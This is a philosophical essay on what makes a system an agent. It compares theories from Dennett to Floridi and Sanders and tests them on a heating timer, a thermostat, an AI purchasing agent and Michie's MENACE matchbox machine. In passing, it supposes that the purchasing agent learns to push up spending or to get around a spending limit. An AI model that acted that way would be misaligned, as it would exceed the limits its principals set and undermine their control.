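The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we can recognise an agent without first finding its beliefs. People can predict a chess program's moves without knowing its code, by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. He called this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. By his definition, any system that we can predict "usefully and voluminously" in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

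The evidence for agency is therefore observable behaviour. Suppose the office manager assumes that the purchasing agent wants a stocked kitchen for under £200 and that it believes what it reads on the shops' websites. The manager can then predict that it will look for another shop when milk becomes expensive and try again after a declined card. If such predictions keep coming true in new situations, the purchasing agent is an intentional system, even though nobody has inspected its weights. The predictions would be much the same if the manager had to approve every order, so agency on this account doesn't depend on operational autonomy.

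The timer clearly fails. If it wanted a warm house by seven, it would start the heating earlier in a cold snap, but it never does. Its schedule predicts all its behavior. The thermostat is a borderline case. Treating it as wanting 20 degrees gives correct predictions, but very few of them, and its wiring diagram gives the same ones. Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as a very humble intentional system.

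Many philosophers think Dennett's account makes agency depend too much on the observer. Whether a system has goals seems to be a fact about the system, not about what somebody finds useful for predicting it. List keeps Dennett's method but treats its success only as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Physicists reason similarly when they take the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity exists.

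List asks whether an AI system could have free will, and proposes three conditions: the system must be an intentional agent, it must have alternative possibilities to choose from, and its intentional states must control what it does. A deterministic program seems to fail the second condition, because its exact state at one moment fixes what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, the manager might describe the purchasing agent as having £60 left and one bag of coffee in stock. A vast number of internal states fit that description, and some may lead the agent to buy a cheap brand while others lead it to buy an expensive one. Both purchases are then possible at the level at which we describe choices, even though each internal state has only one successor.

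A goal controls an action only if the system would not have acted that way without the goal, and with it would do the same again in similar circumstances. If the purchasing agent reliably picks the cheaper tea when it has a budget, but not when the budget is unlimited, the budget goal meets this condition. The goal also explains the purchases better than a list of the chip's operations does, because changing the goal changes the purchases systematically.

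List does not grant free will to every system that the stance fits. We can describe a chess computer or a thermostat as choosing, but a simple rule linking inputs to outputs explains each equally well, so List withholds free will from both. An AI system would qualify if it were so complex that non-intentional explanations were practically infeasible. This condition is the weakest step in the argument, because whether an explanation is feasible depends on who is trying to give it. The office manager probably couldn't give a mechanical explanation of a pocket calculator either.

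The philosopher Sven Nyholm denies that AI systems act on their own at all, because people initiate, supervise and manage what the systems do. List replies that a system's agency can be dormant between tasks, like that of a hibernating animal. This seems right, because how often a person has to start the system affects its operational autonomy but doesn't settle what the system does while it is running.

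### A system that keeps itself going

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009) take living things as their model instead of reasoning adults. They belong to enactivism, a school that explains the mind through an organism's activity in its surroundings. They set three conditions for agency:

- **Individuality.** The system is distinct from its environment, and it draws that boundary itself instead of leaving it to an observer.
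- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system does something by itself in its environment. It is a source of activity and does not merely react to outside forces.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity according to a goal or norm, which comes from its own organisation.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water, it spends its own energy on swimming, and finding sugar is good for it because it would otherwise die. Tomczyk reports an example that shows why normativity matters. A person with Parkinson's disease is a distinct individual, and their tremor originates inside them, but nobody regards the tremor as something the person does. The tremor serves none of the person's values, so it can't succeed or fail.

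The underlying idea comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called it autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components. Di Paolo argued that for agency, a system must also be able to adapt, because it might produce itself and still have no way to compensate when conditions got worse.

None of the three test cases qualifies as an agent. A manufacturer decided where the timer ends and the rest of the heating system begins, and only the householder cares whether it switches on at the right time. The thermostat does regulate something, but a warm room doesn't help keep the thermostat in existence. The purchasing agent is far more elaborate but fails for the same reason. If the kitchen runs out of coffee, only the staff suffer, and the vendor pays for the servers that keep the software running. It is also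 unclear which components belong to the purchasing agent, and Tomczyk argues that designers always set the boundaries of artificial systems.

On this account, behaviour alone cannot establish agency, because the right kind of organisation has to produce the behaviour. But most of the relevant facts are not in the model's weights. Someone can judge whether the purchasing agent has agency without knowing how the model works inside, if they know who built it, who pays for its electricity and what happens to it when it fails.

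Enactivists use "autonomy" to mean self-maintaining organisation, which differs from both operational autonomy and self-government. A goldfish needs frequent human involvement because it depends on its owner for food and clean water, but it meets all three conditions for agency. The timer needs no human involvement from October to spring, but it is not an agent by those conditions.

People also act in ways that threaten their survival. A hunger striker acts deliberately and follows a norm, but does the opposite of maintaining herself. Enactivists can reply that an agent may maintain more than its metabolism. Barandiaran argues that autonomy can also be sensorimotor, and others describe social forms, so the striker might be sustaining her identity as a member of a movement. This answers the objection, but makes it harder to exclude machines in principle. Tomczyk accepts this consequence and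 expects an artificial agent, if anyone ever builds one, to function like an organism without being alive. Tomczyk also argues that groups, and people combined with their devices, can meet the conditions because their living members do the maintaining. The office together with its purchasing software might therefore be an agent, although the software alone is not.

### Agency borrowed from people

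On the enactivist account, the purchasing agent does not count as an agent, partly because its purposes come from people. Other philosophers think those purposes are what give a machine its agency. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon describes and then criticises the three roles that Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman (2014) say an artefact can play.

An artefact may contribute to a result in combination with people, as the timer does. Johnson distinguishes such artefacts from tools like hammers because designers have built the task into the artefact. An artefact may also act for somebody, as a stockbroker acts for a client. Trading platforms now do much of the broker's work within set limits, without anyone specifying each step. The purchasing agent acts for the firm in this way, and the thermostat arguably acts for a householder who would otherwise keep going to the boiler. The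 remaining role is autonomous agency. Johnson and Noorman allow that machines can be autonomous in the engineering sense, but they reserve moral autonomy, which requires choosing freely, for humans, so a traffic light and a traffic officer differ morally even though they do the same job at a junction.

Tollon accepts that artefacts can contribute to results and act for people, but objects to both uses of "autonomous". Against the engineering sense, Tollon follows Richard Alterman, who pointed out that developers prepare a system, run it until they hit an error, repair it and run it again. Because people take part throughout this cycle, Tollon concludes that "independence from human control" does not describe anything at the level of design. That conclusion is too strong, because people can log each repair as an intervention and use the log to judge how autonomous the system is between repairs.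 The argument does show that a claim of autonomy has to state the period it covers.

Popa gives a fuller theory of how a machine derives its agency from people, using the example of software that monitors a patient's mental health. The software may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody programmed and may set its own sub-goals. But its overall goal, improving the patient's health, belongs to the people who designed and approved it. Popa grants the software "minimal agency" and reserves the more advanced kind for those who pursue goals of their own. Running without human intervention is not enough even for minimal agency, so the timer and the thermostat would not have it. The purchasing agent would qualify, with a goal that belongs to the firm and the vendor.

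Popa takes the conditions for minimal agency from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, but lets designers supply the norm. On Tomczyk's reading, the norm must come from the system's own organisation. This difference alone changes whether the purchasing agent counts as having agency.

Human goals are appealing as evidence because people can state them in plain language. Popa concedes that it may be impossible to find the step at which a learning system went wrong, but an investigator can still compare the system's inputs and outputs with what its designers intended. This works only if the vendor is open about its goals. An instruction to favour a partner's coffee would also be a human goal, but the vendor would be keeping it secret. Popa leaves such cases to regulators, who should hold companies to account when their real goals differ from the stated ones.

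Followers of Wittgenstein object that a machine is only an artefact, since a causal description covers everything it does. Popa replies that the idea of minimal agency still usefully separates AI systems from simpler artefacts. A hammer's shape shows what it is for, but the causal chain in a learning system is too long to follow, and the system's purpose explains its behaviour better than the chain does.

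The account is less convincing when training produces a tendency that nobody wanted. If the purchasing agent has learnt to steer towards higher spending, that may be neither the firm's goal nor the vendor's. Popa would treat it as a failure to serve the intended goal and a reason to improve the design. That may well be right for deciding who should answer for the overspending, but a manager who wants to predict what the system will buy next month needs to know about the tendency, whether or not anyone intended it. Chai and Railton also resist tying agency to other people's goals. They agree that humans set most of the goals of today's AI systems, but they don't think the general idea of agency requires this, since natural agents revise their final goals as well as their plans.

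### Making a difference in a network

Bruno Latour's account is the most inclusive, because it counts anything that contributes to an action as an "actant". The timer, the thermostat and the purchasing agent all qualify. We can identify an actant by what changes when someone removes or replaces it. Without the timer, for example, the householder has to get up at six to switch on the boiler. Opacity matters to this account mainly because it can conceal participants, such as the clerks who allegedly completed Nate's purchases.

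This account sharply separates agency from operational autonomy. Human involvement reduces a machine's autonomy but does not make the machine any less of an actant, since a person and a machine can both affect the same result.

Johnson and Noorman object to treating humans and artefacts as interchangeable parts of a moral action, and their traffic light example illustrates the objection well. A follower of Latour can reply that listing the light and the officer together does not make them morally equal. It only keeps an investigator from deciding in advance which contributors matter, and so overlooking a clerk or a search ranking. This makes Latour's account useful for tracing how a result came about, but not for finding out whether the purchasing agent has a goal.

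### The verdicts side by side

| Account | Where the evidence lies | Timer | Thermostat | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires cause the action (Davidson) | Inside the software | No | No | Undecided until someone finds what caused its orders |
| The intentional stance predicts it (Dennett) | In its behaviour | No | Barely | Yes, if the predictions keep succeeding |
| The stance explains it better than a plain rule (List) | In its behaviour and in the rival explanations | No | No | Yes, if no simpler explanation will do |
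| It maintains itself (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) | In how it came to exist and what keeps it going | No | No | No |
| It plays a role for people (Johnson and Noorman) | In its design and use | Contributes | Contributes, and arguably acts for someone | Acts for the firm |
| It serves human goals (Popa) | In the designers' goals | No | No | Minimal agency |
| It makes a difference (Latour) | In its effects on other participants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

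People could agree on every fact about the purchasing agent and still fill in the last column differently. Anyone who has to judge such a system should therefore choose an account that suits the decision at hand and state which one they used. A manager who fears that the software will get around a spending limit needs to predict what it will do, and the intentional stance is designed for prediction. An investigator tracing an odd order should start with Latour's question about who and what contributed. Davidson's account is the only one in the table that requires access to the software's internal states to reach a verdict.

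### Self-government as a further demand

Deciding that the purchasing agent is an agent does not show that it governs itself. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of agency.

Basic agency is goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and a bacterium has it. The criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, borrowed from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, make this definition more specific.

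Full autonomous agency is what we have called self-government. The agent must set and rank its own goals, have a worthwhile range of options, and be able to examine and revise its values. The philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated the need for worthwhile options with a man stuck in a pit who can choose whether to drink a drop of water now or later, but is not directing his own life.

Moral agency means that moral requirements can and ought to guide what the agent does. A bear that steals food from campers is an agent, but it doesn't deserve blame.

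Formosa and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI systems lacked even basic agency. They described language models as purely reactive and unable to adapt to new contexts. That description is now out of date, because a purchasing agent that notices a declined card and tries another shop is adapting, at least within its task. They also argued that designers fix a system's objectives in advance. This point doesn't depend on the state of the technology, but natural selection fixed the bacterium's objectives too. The bacterium differs from an AI system in that its goal is its own survival, so their conclusion depends on accepting something like the enactivist account.

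Formosa and colleagues' case against self-government is stronger. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, except that the systems cannot critically revise the values imposed on them. The purchasing agent can write a fluent criticism of its spending rules if the manager asks, but writing it changes neither the model's weights nor the vendor's instructions. Formosa and colleagues think a future system that weighs moral considerations across many new situations might be a limited moral agent even without consciousness.

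The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) offer conditions that are easier to apply to a particular decision. As Battaglia explains in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (2026), they hold people morally responsible only for actions over which they have "guidance control". This requires two things of the mechanism that produces the action, such as a person's ordinary deliberation:

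- **Responsiveness to reasons.** The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, including moral ones. It recognises them in an intelligible pattern, and at least sometimes it would lead to a different action if there were good reason for one.
- **Ownership.** The mechanism must be the agent's own. The agent understands that its actions come from this mechanism and takes responsibility for them.

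Someone who would keep compulsively washing their hands even in a burning house is not responsive to reasons. Ownership is a separate condition. If a scientist secretly implanted a device that made all of someone's decisions, the device might respond to reasons very well, but it would not be that person's own mechanism.

The office manager can test responsiveness without seeing the purchasing agent's workings. The manager might tell the agent that the maker has recalled the new coffee, or that the growers use forced labour, and see whether the order changes. One success would show little, but a sensible pattern over many cases would be good evidence. Ownership is harder to test because it depends on the agent's history and on how it regards itself. The statement "I take responsibility for this order" is very weak evidence of ownership because the agent can easily produce it.

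Battaglia argues that autonomous systems cannot properly satisfy either condition, because human autonomy depends on people holding one another to account. In his account, machines produce outputs but don't make commitments or respond to challenges. This is wrong about how language models behave, since they give reasons and often withdraw an answer when someone challenges it. The argument is more plausible as a claim about standing. The manager can complain to the purchasing agent, but the agent has no money to repay the firm and no position to lose.

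Tollon has a more general worry about requiring self-government, which is that Johnson bases moral autonomy on a mysterious freedom in human decisions, so nobody could apply the concept with confidence before solving the problem of free will. This is a good objection to Johnson, but Fischer and Ravizza designed their conditions to hold even if earlier causes determine everything people do. Tollon also points to less metaphysical accounts of autonomy, such as acting without coercion or manipulation.

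### Whether autonomy and agency are the same thing

Some authors treat autonomy and agency as interchangeable, and they may have good reasons. Researchers who vary only a system's autonomy in an experiment may find it convenient to use one word for both. Enactivists tie the two closely together because they think an agent has to be a self-maintaining system. Wilson and colleagues, drawing on Davidson's account, argue that an action is autonomous to the extent that it comes from the actor's own intentions, beliefs and desires, which are also what make it intentional. They conclude that "autonomy and intentionality can be used somewhat interchangeably" in describing an action, which is reasonable given what they mean by autonomy.

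Problems arise when someone draws a conclusion about agency from a measure of operational autonomy. Wilson and colleagues do this with the 0-to-5 scale for driving automation. They write that moving up the scale shifts the intentional decision from the driver to the car, although they had already explained that such scales rank how much a system can do without human intervention. A car could move up the scale without acquiring any beliefs or desires. They also say that an action on behalf of someone else is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other person's mental states. But a trainee buyer who carries out the manager's wishes still acts intentionally, so even on their own definition an action can show agency without being fully autonomous.

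Others consider it a mistake to equate autonomy with agency. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, thinks people treat the words as synonyms because the ideas are connected, and lists writers on technology and on mental capacity law who conflate them. Lucy defends a "thin" view of agency, in which an agent must be aware of the world, deliberate about it and have some control over how it acts in it. Many animals seem to qualify. The thin view leaves out autonomy, which is a more complex notion.

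In an article previously titled *Structural Conditions of Agency and the Misattribution of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Kahl objects to inferring agency from operational autonomy. Software that carries out tasks by itself, which engineers may call "agentic", is not necessarily an agent in the sense that matters for responsibility and authority. Kahl argues that this kind of agency requires a single source of evaluation that remains coherent across incompatible possible futures, and that planning and optimisation presuppose such a source and cannot create it. On this view, a system that works to other people's standards is not the author of those standards.

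Lucy and Kahl agree that autonomy and agency differ, but Kahl sets a much higher bar for agency. An animal that deliberates could pass Lucy's test without being answerable for anything, whereas Kahl means the kind of agency that matters for responsibility. Kahl's warning is sound even if one rejects the theory behind it. When the firm switched off the approval rule, the purchasing agent's operational autonomy rose sharply, but that gave nobody a reason to blame the software instead of the people who had chosen the setting.

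## Whether a system is an agent only because its workings are hidden

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that whether something is an agent depends on which of its features an observer takes into account. By their criteria, a program that learns can be an agent while its code is closed and no longer be one when the code is open. The vendor's secrecy would then be part of what makes the purchasing agent an agent, not just an obstacle to finding out whether it is one. The office manager and the vendor's engineer could disagree about whether it is an agent without either being wrong.

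### Observables and levels of abstraction

The argument uses a method from computer science. Floridi's *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* defines an observable as a variable with a set of possible values, together with a statement of the feature it represents. The colour of a traffic light in Rome is an observable with the values red, amber and green. In Oxford it needs a fourth value, because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle.

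A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine merchant might use maker, region, vintage and price, while a taster uses colour, acidity and fruit. Both are right about the wine, but they can answer different questions about it. Adding observables to a level produces a lower, more detailed one.

Leaving observables out can make an orderly process look random. Floridi imagines watching a game of chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column appears to stay still, and whether a move captures a piece seems random. A second person who sees only the rows has the same problem. If the two combine their notes, they can reconstruct the whole game, and it no longer looks random.

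### Three criteria for an agent

Floridi and Sanders propose three criteria, each of which applies only at a stated level of abstraction:

- **Interactivity.** The system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy.** The system can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability.** The system can change the rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy here is part of agency and doesn't depend on how many people help the system. We can call it "unprompted change" to distinguish it from operational autonomy. Misselhorn, who writes on machine ethics, also treats a technical kind of autonomy as part of agency, with autonomy and intelligence as the two dimensions along which agents differ.

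Suppose an observer can see only whether the boiler is on. The heating timer then shows unprompted change, because the boiler comes on at six with no visible trigger, but it is neither interactive nor adaptable. The thermostat is interactive, because it responds to the room's temperature, but it does nothing unprompted. Neither is an agent. In *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature*, Floridi (2021) reaches the same conclusion about a hospital thermostat that also monitors the patients' well-being. He thinks it would become an agent if it also had autonomy and could regulate its own criteria for operating.

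The level matters even for a rock. Someone who watches a rock for ten seconds from ten metres away sees no response to anything. But the rock erodes over a long period, and it absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night, so the same observer would call it interactive if they had better instruments or more patience.

### The pendulum and the learning software

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, apply the criteria to a swinging pendulum. If the observables leave out gravity and air resistance, the pendulum seems to move by itself, so it shows unprompted change but is neither interactive nor adaptable. They say it becomes adaptable when the observer takes air resistance into account, and interactive when the observer also notices the whistling sound it makes in the air. If gravity is still left out, the pendulum now seems to meet all three criteria, though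 they don't say so.

Floridi and Sanders's other example is a program that learns. A user who records its inputs and outputs sees it respond to requests, act in ways the requests don't determine, and treat the same request differently after more experience, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who reads the code finds that the program is simply following rules, so it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. They associate the user's level with commercial software and the reader's level with open-source software.

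Floridi then adds the step that gives secrecy its role. Vendors bar the users of most current software from looking at the code, so a level that conceals the code is the appropriate one for it. The case for saying that opacity partly makes agency is therefore as follows:

1. Whether a system is an agent depends on a level of abstraction, and there is no verdict that holds apart from any level.
2. At a level that leaves out the code, a program that learns meets all three criteria.
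3. For a user who cannot see the code, that level is the appropriate one.
4. So the program is an agent for that user, and would not be if the appropriate level included the code.

This differs from the ordinary way hidden workings mislead people. Spectators who thought the Turk played chess by clockwork had a false belief, and seeing the man inside would have corrected it. The user of the learning program may have no false beliefs, since everything the user says about the inputs and outputs remains true after the vendor publishes the code.

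Hiding more of a system's workings doesn't always make it more of an agent, though. Floridi describes a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. An observer who measures only the electrical properties sees them change unprompted, which isn't enough to make the paint an agent. If the observer also measures the vibrations, the paint counts as an agent, but it stops counting as one if the observer learns that the vibrations directly determine the changes.

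### A learning machine made of matchboxes

The matchbox machine is the best example for checking the argument because everyone can understand all of it. Donald Michie built it in 1960 to play noughts and crosses, and called it MENACE. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes 287 boxes, one for each essentially different position the opening player can face. *MENACE*, a web page by someone who built a copy in 2016, lists 304 boxes for that copy. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move.

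To find the machine's move, a person takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition catches one bead, and the bead's colour gives the move. Michie started with four beads of each colour in the box for the machine's first move, three for its second, two for its third and one for its fourth. After a defeat, the person removes the chosen bead from each box used in the game. After a draw, the person adds one extra bead of the chosen colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three.

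The opening box offers three moves, since the four corners are equivalent and so are the four sides. It starts with four beads for each move, so the chance of opening in the centre is 4 in 12, or 33%. If the machine opens in the centre and wins, the box then holds 7 centre beads out of 15, and the chance rises to 47%. If it loses, the chance falls to 3 in 11, or 27%. Later boxes change faster. By the machine's fourth move only three squares are free, with one bead for each, so a single defeat permanently rules out the move it made from that box.

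Floridi considers the machine at three levels:

| What the observer sees | Interactivity | Unprompted change | Adaptability | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board during one game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A series of games and their results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the beads and the written rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

During one game, the opponent's move is an input and the machine's reply is an output, so the machine is interactive. Floridi also counts it as autonomous because the position on the board doesn't determine the reply. But an observer can't tell from one game whether the machine's way of choosing moves ever changes.

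Suppose the machine opens in the centre ten times and draws every game. The opening box then contains 14 centre beads out of 22, so the machine's chance of opening in the centre rises from 33% to 64%. An observer who recorded enough games could detect such shifts with ordinary statistics, without knowing that the beads existed.

An observer who sees the boxes can say that the machine always uses the same rule, playing each move with a probability equal to its share of the beads. The 33% and the 64% both follow from this rule. Only the number of beads has changed, and that number is part of the state this observer sees. So the same events count as a change of rule at the level where the beads are hidden and a change of state at the level where they are visible.

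This reasoning applies to any system that learns by storing something. The system's rule appears to change if the observer ignores what is stored, but a fixed rule explains all its behavior once the stored information is counted as an input. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps a file of notes. In January the manager rejects some decaffeinated coffee, the agent records this, and it never orders decaf again. To the manager, the agent has changed how it shops, but the vendor's engineer sees that the weights are the same and the file they read is longer.

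It also matters when the observer starts watching. Michie also had a computer program simulate the machine, and when both sides were learning, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. Someone who began recording only then might see steady results and conclude that neither side adapted. An observer who had watched from the start would be using the same level of abstraction, so "closed" and "open" don't fully determine what an observer concludes, even about a device this simple.

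### The user's view and the designer's view

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept the method but judge moral agency from the designer's view rather than the user's. They imagine that a table controls what an artificial agent does, and that the agent can modify the table not at all, partly, or fully. If it can't modify the table, the designer's view distinguishes it from a human agent. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent, however it looks to the user, and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

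A good reason to give the designer's view priority is that the designer can predict what the user will see, but the user can't reconstruct what the designer sees. Someone who knows the beads and the written rules can calculate how often the matchbox machine will open in the centre, but the record of games alone isn't enough to work out exactly which beads are in which box.

Still, the designer's view leaves the question about adaptability open. The matchbox machine can't change its written rules, but every game changes its beads. Whether it can modify its table, with help from the person who moves the beads, therefore depends on whether the table consists of the rules or the beads. Michie knew everything about the machine and would still have had to decide which to call the table. A language model raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because training produced the weights and no designer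 chose them one by one.

The contrast between humans and machines may also depend on how little we know about brains, which is itself a kind of opacity. Nobody has a designer's view of a person. If neuroscientists found fixed rules by which brains update their connections, the reasoning used to deny adaptability to software whose workings we can see would apply to people as well. The claim about responsibility is more secure, since software has a designer who can answer for it and a person doesn't. Grodzinsky and colleagues think the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even when the agent can rewrite its whole table.

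### Objections to the three criteria

The pendulum example suggests that the criteria are too weak. Few people would accept that a weight on a string becomes an agent when someone hears it whistle. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a level of abstraction that leaves out gravity is a bad one for studying pendulums. That is true, but then the choice of level, rather than the criteria, excludes the pendulum.

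The autonomy criterion also seems to change its meaning. By definition, it requires a change of state without a stimulus, but after its opening move the matchbox machine moves only in reply to its opponent. Floridi calls it autonomous because an observer of the game can't tell which reply will come. That makes the machine unpredictable, but its replies are still prompted. If unpredictability is enough for autonomy, then hiding a system's workings will often make it autonomous, just as hiding the rows of the chessboard made captures look random. The system would then meet part of the definition of agency because its workings were hidden, and nobody would have learnt anything about it.

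Floridi also has trouble denying that the open machine is adaptable. He remarks that if a system stores its transition rules as part of its visible internal state, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. The matchboxes seem to fit this description, since the beads determine how the machine chooses and everyone can see them. So it would be just as reasonable to say that the machine adapts even when its workings are visible.

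Critics have published the more general objection that no level of abstraction is natural. Floridi relies on natural levels when he says that learning software is an agent at some of them. If the critics are right, the level that leaves out the code is appropriate for the user only because the vendor has closed the code. I think this is a fair criticism of the word "natural", but the argument needs only the weaker claim that a user has to judge from what is available. Under that weaker claim, it matters a lot whether the verdict is meant to describe the system or only the best judgement this user can make.

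Other critics complain that Floridi and Sanders define moral agency too broadly, since they count any agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Someone could accept this complaint and still keep the three criteria for agency in general.

### Four conditions and a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from software to all systems. They adapt Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account into four conditions, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. They argue that an observer can't apply any of these conditions without a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

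The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A learning program built on a neural network raises the same question about where the agent's boundary lies. An engineer could include the whole network and its random-number generator in the agent, or only the last few layers. The choice can change some important things, such as which policy is best for the agent.

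When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, falling does not seem to be the wall's own action, but a bird flapping its wings does seem to originate the movement. Researchers have developed a method for finding agents in a causal model, but the result depends on which variables the modeller included. In some cases, the method finds an agent with one plausible set of variables but not with another.

Any behaviour fits some goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Reinforcement learning has a precise version of this problem. Suppose we try to infer a system's goal by finding a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, that would make the system's behaviour the best possible. A function that assigns zero to every outcome always works, because it makes every behaviour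 equally good. Researchers need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to exclude such answers.

A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts in one sense, because its outputs vary with its inputs, but not in another, because the rule connecting them is fixed. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh observed in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

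Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency has to be relative to a frame. They say their argument is purely philosophical, and they offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof.

The argument about boundaries is the least troubling. A parcel weighs more with its box than without it, so we have to say what we are weighing, but that doesn't make weight mysterious. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may differ in kind from the other conditions, and they don't rest their case on it. An enactivist would object more strongly, since a bacterium has a membrane whether or not anyone observes it.

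The argument about goals draws too strong a conclusion. Because many goals fit the same behaviour, watching the behaviour isn't enough to identify a system's goal, but the system may still have one. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour underdetermines reward "without intervention", which suggests that an experimenter who changes the system's circumstances could learn more than one who only watches.

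The four claims also don't fully support the conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that the frame affects the verdict on goals for nearly all systems, on adaptation for many, and on the source of action in some cases. Even if an observer always needs a frame, some systems could therefore get the same verdict in every reasonable one. With a boundary at its casing, the heating timer receives no input from October to spring, so it can't respond to any during that time. It therefore fails the condition of adaptation whichever goal or causal variables someone chooses.

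### Whether the verdict is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choice of each commitment "arbitrary". Velocity is a useful comparison because it depends on a frame of reference, yet nobody regards it as a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the seats and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and 60 km/h would be wrong in either frame.

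Velocity is not arbitrary, for three reasons. It has a definite value in each frame. A rule converts its value in one frame to its value in another, in this case by adding the speed of the train. Some facts are the same in every frame, such as whether the passenger catches up with the tea trolley.

Agency has some of this structure. For the matchbox machine, the question has a reasonably definite answer at each of Floridi's levels, and we have seen how the percentages at one level follow from the beads at another. Everyone who sees the whole series should also accept that the results of earlier games affect how the machine plays later ones. People who disagree about whether it "adapts" are disagreeing about whether to count the beads as state or as rule.

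However, this conversion works in only one direction, because a record of games doesn't determine the contents of the boxes, whereas the passenger's speed relative to the track can be converted back into speed relative to the seats. Abel and colleagues' frames are even less like those used for velocity, because nobody has yet defined them precisely enough to convert a verdict in one into a verdict in another.

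Frames for agency are also easier to rank than frames of reference in physics. Physicists have no reason to treat a passenger's velocity relative to the track as truer than the velocity relative to the seats. But a frame in which a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, an example from Abel and colleagues, is worse than one in which it has no goal, because adding the goal doesn't help predict anything. Floridi and Sanders reject the idea that "anything goes" once someone has stated a level of abstraction. They would compare levels by how well they fit together, use the data fully, and meet the needs of explanation and prediction. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible principle, which they connect with Dennett's intentional stance.

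So a verdict that depends on a frame isn't arbitrary if the frame is stated and there is a reason for choosing it. The reason usually comes from what someone wants to do. The manager who wants to forecast next month's orders has good reason to include the purchasing agent's past orders, and no reason to include the voltage in the vendor's chips. But two people with different purposes may reach different verdicts, and they can't always use a ranking by prediction to decide whose purpose matters more.

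### Does operational autonomy depend on a frame?

Operational autonomy also depends on the frame we choose. The Turk chose its moves without outside help if we count the man inside as part of the machine, but it had almost no autonomy if we count him as a person helping it. The figure from the purchasing log was 55% or 95.5%, depending on whether the vendor counted purchases or steps, and the period matters too. Tollon thinks that "autonomous" fails to describe how people design such systems, but allows that it may still apply at the level of description.

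The frame for operational autonomy, by contrast, specifies which people, tasks and period to count. It does not include the computation, so publishing the purchasing agent's weights would not change the figure. Anyone with a complete log can also convert between the figure for purchases and the figure for steps, so operational autonomy resembles velocity more than agency does.

Whether a system meets Floridi and Sanders's autonomy criterion depends on what the observer sees and treats as an input. The heating timer shows unprompted change to someone who sees only the boiler. If the observer treats the clock's signal as an input to the switch, the switch is responding to a stimulus, so its change no longer counts as unprompted. But nobody has touched the timer in either case, so its operational autonomy is the same.

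Automating the matchbox machine greatly increased its operational autonomy without strengthening the case for calling it an agent. In the original machine, a person has to find every box, shake it and tilt it, and then move the beads after every game. By any count of human involvement, it has hardly any operational autonomy, although it passes Floridi's criterion for autonomy at all three levels. Michie's simulation on a Pegasus 2 computer played both sides at about a game a second, with no one handling beads. Its designers had changed some details of how it learnt, but an observer who saw only a series of games would have the same grounds for calling either machine an agent.

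### Following rules and adapting

Floridi and Sanders say that reading the code of learning software shows it to be "simply following rules". A reader might conclude that the software never really adapted and that the user was misled by appearances.

Their own method gives a reason to resist this. When they combine several levels into one description of a system, they require the levels to be consistent. Whatever happens at the detailed level, translated into the terms of the abstract one, must be something the abstract description allows. A correct account of the beads therefore has to reproduce the record of games, including the rise in centre openings from 33% to 64%. The fixed rule explains this change in the machine's play, so it can't also show that the play didn't change.

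Some features are not visible at every level. In Floridi's example, someone who observes a single coin toss sees heads or tails and can't say whether the coin is fair, while someone who observes many tosses can. The coin can be fair even though each toss, taken alone, is just a piece of metal landing. List's defence of alternative possibilities relies on a similar point.

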